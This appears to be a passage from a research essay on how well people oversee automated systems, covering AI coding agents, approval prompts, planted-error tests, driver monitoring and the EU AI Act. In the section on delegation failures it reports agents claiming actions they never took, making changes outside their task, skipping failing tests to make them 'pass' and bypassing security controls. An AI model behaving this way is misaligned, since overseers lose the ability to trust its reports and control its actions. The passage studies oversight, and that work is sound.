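| The loss is only 50 minutes | 8% |
| The loss is 5,000 minutes | 0.08% |
| The check finds one error in ten | 4% |
| The check takes 20 minutes | 8% |

A more thorough check can be worth the extra time if errors are common. A 10-minute check that finds 90% of errors is a better choice than the 2-minute check when the chance of error is above 4%. Below that, it catches too few additional errors to justify the extra eight minutes.

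The formula leaves out the time and effort needed to fix an error once the check has found it. If fixing it takes an hour, *L* should be the loss minus that hour. The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous, such as the deletion of a company's only customer records. Finally, it treats all the effort and losses as if they fell on one person. *L* may fall on someone else, so a check that is worthwhile overall may not seem so to the person who has to make it.

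### What 100 clean runs can prove

People seldom know *p*, and usually estimate it from the agent's record. Suppose an agent has completed 100 tasks without an error. If its true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the record rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* tasks without an error, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so it takes about 375 such tasks to bring it down to the 0.8% threshold.

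The upper limit is cautious, and the true rate may be much lower. After 100 clean runs, someone who initially thought every rate equally likely would estimate it at one in 102, or just under 1%. Even that estimate is slightly above the threshold, so the 2-minute check is still worth the time.

A run counts as clean only if somebody looked for errors and would have found them. If the check finds half of all errors, 100 runs without a detected error put the upper limit on the error rate at 6%, and it takes about 750 such runs to get below 0.8%. Unchecked runs are evidence about the error rate only if their errors would have come to light anyway. Once a person stops checking, they may grow more confident with each task while learning nothing about the error rate.

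An agent's record of correct work applies only to similar work by the same version of the agent. For example, a hundred correct summaries are little evidence that it will get a tax calculation right.

### Silent defects

A silent defect is an error in finished work that passes the visible checks and appears only on closer examination. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests how often programmers find such defects in an agent's code, which gives some idea of how large *d* is.

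Each of 36 programmers did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three, and used an agent to write a function for each task. In every round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a defect the tests missed, and one with an error that made the automatic tests fail. The failed tests came with a comment exposing the problem. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could move on, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

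In the billing task, for instance, the program had to work out what a club member owed from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the mistake, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was a very poor guide to whether the work was right.

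Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of this gap is probably the time it took to make the repair, so we can't conclude that another five minutes would have revealed the defects they missed. But they also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), and may have been reading and thinking during that time.

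People knew more about their effort than about their success. They rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. A programmer may therefore learn more by asking "did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "am I sure it's right?"

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

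| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in ways that did not follow this sequence. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five other tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognize what it meant.

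More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit the earlier evidence that people who learn programming with AI may lack the debugging skill they need to supervise it.

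The chance of finding a defect also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the easiest. If a check took 2 minutes and a missed defect lost 500, checking would be worthwhile when the chance of a defect was above 5% for the hardest task and above 0.5% for the easiest. Yet participants' confidence hardly varied between tasks, so they apparently could not tell which of their checks were likely to miss a defect.

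A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but one of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. This resembles the way people gradually stop monitoring a machine that keeps working, but here a single success may have been enough. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups did partly different tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive. Across the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

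The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect.

It is unclear whether programmers would do better or worse at work than in the study. A third of the agent's functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, which should have made participants suspicious. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Programmers at work also know more about what their software is for.

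Some signs that a check may have tested very little are:

- Every test came from the agent or from the examples in the original request.
- The person asked the agent whether its work was correct and accepted the answer.
- The person knows that the tests passed but not what they cover.
- A difficult piece of work took no longer to check than a simple one.

### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. The company sells the product and benefits if customers feel comfortable giving it more freedom. It also has usage records that outside researchers can't easily get.

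Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

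These two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can only step in once the agent is working. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons, since privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the sessions.

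Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 97% of the requests are reasonable, a user who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97%, so this figure alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it describes the work in terms the user already understands. People may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better, rather than because they have caught an error.

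To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

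In the formula, *d* fell from 0.17 to 0.05, so each prompt late in a session was worth less than a third as much as an early one, although prompts interrupted the user just as often.

People may do better with their own files, since the testers had no project to lose and worked in an environment that someone else had set up. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click through fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of a long session. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer would take over most of these approvals by default, and a poor score for human reviewers supports that decision. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve more than half.

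According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Have experienced users stopped looking?

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. In its view, they have learned which actions are harmless, no longer waste attention on them, and step in when something goes wrong. Other figures from the company fit this view. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users of Claude Code objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, so they were at least looking at its output.

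The other reading is that people have stopped looking and interrupt only when trouble becomes obvious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A higher rate of interruption doesn't rule this out. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. Its comparison may also be affected by dropout, since people who were unhappy with the agent's work had probably left long before their 750th session.

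Code review records provide more direct evidence because they follow the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that someone has to approve. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue.

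Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But most comments are about problems, so reviewers who find fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more often, however closely they read.

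Yu and colleagues make a stronger case that general improvement in the agents does not explain the rise in approval. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, and later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. They might still have received better code because they learned to give the agents clearer instructions. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

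More counts of approvals and interruptions would not settle the matter. Researchers need to know whether the work was right, and the two readings then predict different results:

| Measure, as users gain experience | If they supervise more efficiently | If they have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions they stop | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Turns they interrupt | Mostly those where the agent is going wrong | Mostly those where it is slow or visibly stuck |
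| Time spent on risky work compared with routine work | A growing difference | Little difference |
| Defects that come to light later, in tasks of equal difficulty | Steady or falling | Rising |

Researchers would have to follow the same users from their first sessions, including those who later gave up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes collecting some of this evidence inside firms, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test. It points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states.

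The second reading has better support for permission prompts, because the testers' experiment measured whether people stopped a known danger. But the experiment covered only single sessions, so it can't show the effect of months of experience. Experienced users may well have stopped reading prompts and started reading plans and results more carefully. That is an improvement only if the dangerous actions show up in the plans and results.

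### What users expect of an agent's conduct

People also judge an agent by how it did the job. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines a delegation failure as a case in which an agent acting for a user doesn't carry out the task in the way the user expected. This includes cases like that of the students who regretted letting an agent send an email they had not seen, but not cases where the agent is simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

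Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running AI models. They found 6,623 descriptions of such failures and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | What users complained of, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
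| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Doing something other than the approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Making changes outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding certain when wrong |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests to make them "pass" |

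The shares describe what people complained about and don't show how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about a failure that annoyed them and can't post about one they never noticed.

Some of these failures keep people from finding problems when they check the finished work. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. Someone who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to check the files. An agent that skips a failing test also hides a problem, because the test results then appear to show that the work succeeded.

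The researchers then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. The failures that users considered most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, including bypassing a security control (the correlation was −0.61). In the formula, *L* therefore tends to be largest where *d* is smallest. But these ratings are opinions, often about failures the user had never experienced, and some users may have rated a failure as serious because it seemed hard to notice.

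The study also gives a reason not to estimate *p* from memory. The researchers asked participants, before showing them any examples, to describe a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Across all the categories, the number of people who recalled a failure unprompted was unrelated to the number who had experienced it. A user who can't remember an agent doing anything wrong may have seen failures without keeping a record of them.

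One participant whose agent had exceeded its task now looks at the actual changes before accepting them, having previously trusted the agent's summary.

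## Testing whether a person's check works, and improving it

Organisations that have people approve an AI agent's work usually keep records such as how much each reviewer approved, how long they took and how many comments they left. These figures don't measure the share of errors the reviewers caught. A reviewer who approved everything may have seen only correct work, or may have missed every mistake. Asking reviewers how confident they are helps little, since the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Measuring the share of errors caught requires knowing where the errors are, and the surest way to know is to insert them deliberately.

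### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, someone slips known errors into a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener a notice that it was a test.

Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but luck can shift the result a lot in a test this small, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 64%. A reviewer whose true rate was 19% would catch 8 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and one whose true rate was 64% would catch 8 or fewer about as rarely.

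An interval this wide can leave it unclear whether the check is worth making. If a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 500 minutes, a check that catches 40% of errors saves time on average when more than 1% of items contain an error. That threshold is 2.1% if the catch rate is 19%, and 0.6% if it is 64%. A reviewer who caught 80 of 200 planted errors would have a much narrower interval, from about 33% to 47%. Small tests are also poor at detecting improvement. If the first reviewer took a course and then caught 12 of 20, the rise could easily be due to chance.

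The catch rate also shows roughly how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found 12 real errors during the test, a catch rate of 40% suggests that there were about 30 in total and that the reviewer missed about 18. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 40% gives a range of 7 to 51 missed errors.

Planting errors to test a reviewer works only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Any reviewer will look good if the planted errors are obvious typing mistakes. Errors that customers reported later are more realistic, but they all got past a reviewer, so they may be harder to find than average. A mixture of those and errors that reviewers caught is probably fairest. The organiser should also count how much correct work the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The organiser also needs a way to stop any planted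 error that the reviewer misses.

Counting the real errors that are discovered later is a useful second measure, but it depends on somebody reporting them. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when investigators contacted it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to the American regulator, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. The NTSB suspects that part of the gap comes from differences in how carmakers find out about crashes, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence that drivers are supervising well.

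### How a test changes behaviour

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the result reflects their best work. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that tests happen but not when. This is fairer than complete secrecy, and if the tests continue, any extra care they take becomes routine.

How often errors are planted also affects the share that people catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If real errors occur in one item in 100, a test that plants them in one item in five may therefore overestimate how many real errors a reviewer catches. But planting 20 errors at the realistic rate requires 2,000 items, which few reviewers can check quickly.

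People also learn to pass a test without doing what it is supposed to measure. Tesla drivers in an IIHS study learned when the car would prompt them to nudge the wheel, and did other things between prompts. Varying the type and position of planted errors makes it harder for people reviewing an agent's work to game the test in this way. Basing the test on the result that matters also helps, because the only way to pass a well-designed planted-error test is to find the errors.

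### Rules for monitoring drivers

Nobody can safely put a stopped car on a motorway to test whether drivers are watching the road, so driver monitoring systems measure where the driver is looking instead. The limits on looking away vary considerably.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has the strictest limits of those compared here. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lets a car earn points for warning a driver who looks away once for 3 to 4 seconds, with the carmaker choosing the exact limit. The car can earn more for warning a driver whose glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. That count ends when the driver looks back at the road long enough to take in the situation. The NTSB gives this time as 2 seconds, but the July 2026 definition does not specify a number.

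Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) guards against cars that perform well only in a familiar test. Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the places the test driver will look, such as the passenger's footwell, and the driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that may partly hide the face. But for short glances, the test driver follows the method the carmaker declares, including how long the driver must look back at the road before the count restarts. The test can confirm that the system works as described, but not that the time the carmaker chose is long enough for someone to notice a hazard.

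The European Union requires new cars and vans to have a distraction warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) applied to new types of vehicle from July 2024, and the Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that all new cars and vans have had to comply since 7 July 2026. The rule covers only long looks away from the road, but the Commission plans to add requirements on intermittent distraction by July 2027.

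| | One long look away | Repeated short looks | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's cars in the 2024 crashes | 5 seconds | Not counted | Ford chose this limit itself |
| EU law | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more | Not yet covered | Makers of all new cars and vans |
| Euro NCAP | 3 to 4 seconds | 10 seconds in total within 30 | Carmakers that want the points |
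| US federal law | No limit | No limit | Nobody |

The technical details in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) make the European law weaker than the table suggests. The required warning counts looks towards the lower part of the cabin, such as the driver's lap, but not towards the windscreen. Carmakers choose how long a glance elsewhere must last to interrupt the timer, and the minimum is a twentieth of a second. A car whose timer restarts after a glance of 0.2 seconds, as Ford's did, could apparently comply. Drivers can switch the warning off until they next start the car. The warning is also allowed to switch itself off while a Level 2 system is running, if that system has appropriate monitoring of its own. A UN regulation based on the European rule passed in March 2026, and other countries can adopt it, according to GlobalAutoRegs'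 *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026. The NTSB asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to require all new cars with Level 2 automation to have the same monitoring improvements it had requested from Ford. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, but no rule on driver monitoring.

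The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, asked Congress to bring Level 2 cars into federal safety programmes for automated vehicles. It argued that these cars had been implicated in more deaths and injuries than cars at Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. This is true of the totals, but there are far more Level 2 cars, so the comparison doesn't show which level is more dangerous per mile.

### Would stricter limits have warned the San Antonio driver?

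The NTSB estimates that the driver in San Antonio looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The estimate adds the 4 seconds he spent looking at the screen just before the crash to two earlier looks away of 5 or 8 seconds each, which had set off Ford's alerts. Most of the first look came more than 30 seconds before the crash, so the total could be as low as 10 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

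It is unclear whether the car would have given an extra warning, because looking at the road for 2 seconds restarts the count and there is no record of his gaze at some of the relevant moments. If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds after the first alert, the count would have reached 10 seconds at least 8 seconds before the crash, when he still had room to stop. But the second alert may have made him look up long enough to restart the count within the next 3 seconds, in which case it would have reached no more than 5 seconds by the time he hit the Honda.

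Euro NCAP's limit on long looks would certainly have helped a little, because each of his two alerts would have come 1 to 5 seconds earlier. The European legal minimum would not have produced a warning in the last 5 seconds, because none of his final glances at the screen lasted 3.5 seconds.

A warning also helps only if the driver acts on it, and this driver went back to the screen soon after his second alert. Euro NCAP therefore also gives points to cars whose collision warnings or emergency braking activate sooner when the driver is distracted. But it tests these systems at 30 to 80 km/h, and he was travelling at 120 km/h.

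In Philadelphia, the phone was probably near the top of the steering wheel. Euro NCAP's list of phone positions includes one in view of the windscreen but leaves out the central area straight ahead of the driver, so even the strictest of these tests could miss a phone held there. On Victor and colleagues' test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and a rule about gaze would not have prevented those collisions either.

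### Training, manual practice and deciding first

Researchers have tried several ways to get people to check more carefully. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could. The researchers recorded how much of the necessary information people looked at to verify each diagnosis before accepting it.

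Participants who had experienced failures during training checked more, though still not everything they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The training is cheap, but someone has to build realistic failures into it. Because the experiment had only 24 participants, it is better evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented errors. The programmers who found more silent defects after seeing the results of their earlier work may have benefited in a similar way.

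Another method is to return the task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants flew three half-hour sessions while a program monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing the program's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the program took over again. For the rest of the experiment, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. Returning the task helped whether everyone took a turn or only those who had been doing badly.

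The manual work took 10 of the 90 minutes, and the benefit lasted for at least part of the 40 minutes that followed. The experiment doesn't show whether it would last a week. A programmer could try this by writing every tenth function by hand, which would also maintain the skill needed to judge the other nine.

In a car, the driver can share the steering with the automated system all the time. The NTSB cites research on Level 2 systems that give way easily when the driver turns the wheel. These hold the lane less precisely, but drivers notice the imprecision and stay more engaged. However, this makes driving less relaxing, and relaxation is the main reason for having the system. The method also can't work with hands-free driving.

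People can also decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately. The others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it.

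With these three designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were only shown an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings would probably have rejected the most effective ones. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed them less.

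More recent experiments study language-model assistants. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with access to answers from an AI search engine. When those answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the assistant gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

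Explanations are therefore a doubtful remedy unless they give the reader something to verify. Both experiments used short questions, however. Deciding first is much harder when an agent has spent an hour writing a program, because the user would have to write the program too. An easier version is to write down a few expected results before opening the agent's work. In the club billing task, the expected result "a charge and an equal refund should leave nothing to pay" takes a few seconds to write and would have exposed the defect.

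### Google's decision to remove the driver

Google tried relying on people to supervise its self-driving cars, then abandoned the approach. In 2012 it lent the cars to employees for their motorway commutes. The employees promised to pay full attention and knew that cameras were recording them. In its October 2015 monthly report, Google said that one had turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company's self-driving business, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on makeup or fallen asleep.

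The company concluded that better software would make such behaviour worse, since people trusted the car more as it improved. It stopped developing features that depended on a driver taking over, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. The European remedy, by contrast, keeps the driver and adds a camera. The US and European policies apply to different cars, although *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) describes them as opposite bets on safety. A camera that monitors the driver is of no use in a driverless car, and a Level 2 car needs controls because its driver must be able to take over.

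### When intervening makes results worse

A human monitor can also do harm, by overruling a machine that was right. Let *p* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the person spoils. The person improves the results only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, the students corrected only slightly more mistakes than they introduced. If the aid had been wrong on six events instead of 12 and the students had behaved the same way, they would have corrected about three errors and introduced about five. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, a person who corrects 40% of its errors reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than one in 2,500 of its correct decisions.

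*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

The formula treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are. A person who spoils five routine decisions but prevents one death has improved the results. Designers can also reduce *f* by limiting what the person may do. Someone who can only pause a bank transfer for an hour can do less damage by mistake than someone who can redirect it. The argument for removing the monitor is strongest when the machine is very reliable, the person has no better information than the machine, and a wrong intervention is as dangerous as a missed one. For example, braking suddenly on a motorway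 can be as dangerous as failing to brake.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes, which implies that they had about 185, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Each comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, as Waymo (2026) explained in June.

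Waymo has a stake in these results, but an independent study by the IIHS supports them. The study, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with human driving in the same places and years. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because Waymo has to report minor contacts that ordinary drivers don't. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard.

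Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics quoted by Infobae object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors, while the average driver may be distracted or have an old car without automatic emergency braking. Part of the difference may therefore come from equipment that a human driver could have too. This matters to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with good brakes, but a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should probably compare them with its existing traffic.

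Philip Koopman argues that totals like these can work as publicity and make unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents seem less important. David Harkey, of the IIHS, thinks the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage; its competitors don't have to disclose theirs. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles.

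Some failures hardly show up in crash rates. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Most human drivers would recognise both situations, so an attentive driver might have prevented these errors.

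Good evidence still shows that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate. It doesn't show how much removing the supervisor helps, because nobody has compared the same cars with and without a supervisor over millions of miles. It also doesn't support treating a Level 2 car as driverless.

### Who oversees a driverless fleet

When a car has no driver, other people oversee it. If a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, for instance at a blocked road, it sends a request to remote staff. The company says the software stays in control of the car and doesn't have to follow their advice. The staff don't watch every journey, so they avoid long, uneventful monitoring, but they have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly.

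Attendants can also run out of capacity. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. An attendant who can handle dozens of cars when they need help at different times may be overwhelmed when the same event affects them all.

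Engineers oversee the fleet more slowly, by looking for patterns in its records and changing the software. Each change can reach thousands of cars, whether it fixes a problem or causes one. People outside the company also do some of the work. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, complained that driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews, who are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", Stillman reports. NHTSA plans to set tests of how automated cars should behave, but it has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would leave firefighters with one less way to move them.

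Anyone who replaces a supervisor with a fleet team can test the team with planted errors too. They could mix recordings of past incidents into the remote staff's live requests, with the car ignoring any answers to the recordings. This would show how often the staff answer wrongly, and whether they do so more often when many requests arrive together.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Some laws require a person to oversee a machine even if nobody has tested whether that person can. The best known is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers high-risk AI systems, including many used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The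 article also says overseers should remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if their mistakes were unrelated. They will catch fewer if both find the same cases difficult or if each relies on the other to catch errors.

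These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards, which could specify how to demonstrate that oversight is effective. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

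Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies assume they can. He compared what 41 policies expected of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, so the overseer may provide little protection. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human appears to be in charge. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

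The experiments on automation bias support much of Green's argument, but how well people perform depends heavily on the task and the design. Someone who judges risk scores poorly may still be good at spotting that a letter went to the wrong address. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that oversight can work if the person has enough power to affect the outcome, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and suitable intentions. On this view, Article 14 demands that those conditions be created, and its mention of automation bias suggests that its drafters knew people don't meet them automatically.

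Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list others, including explaining a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, and slowing the process down. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to speak to a human who can explain why, even if that human is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do, since a reviewer hired to show respect may lack the time or training to find mistakes.

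The overseer may also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

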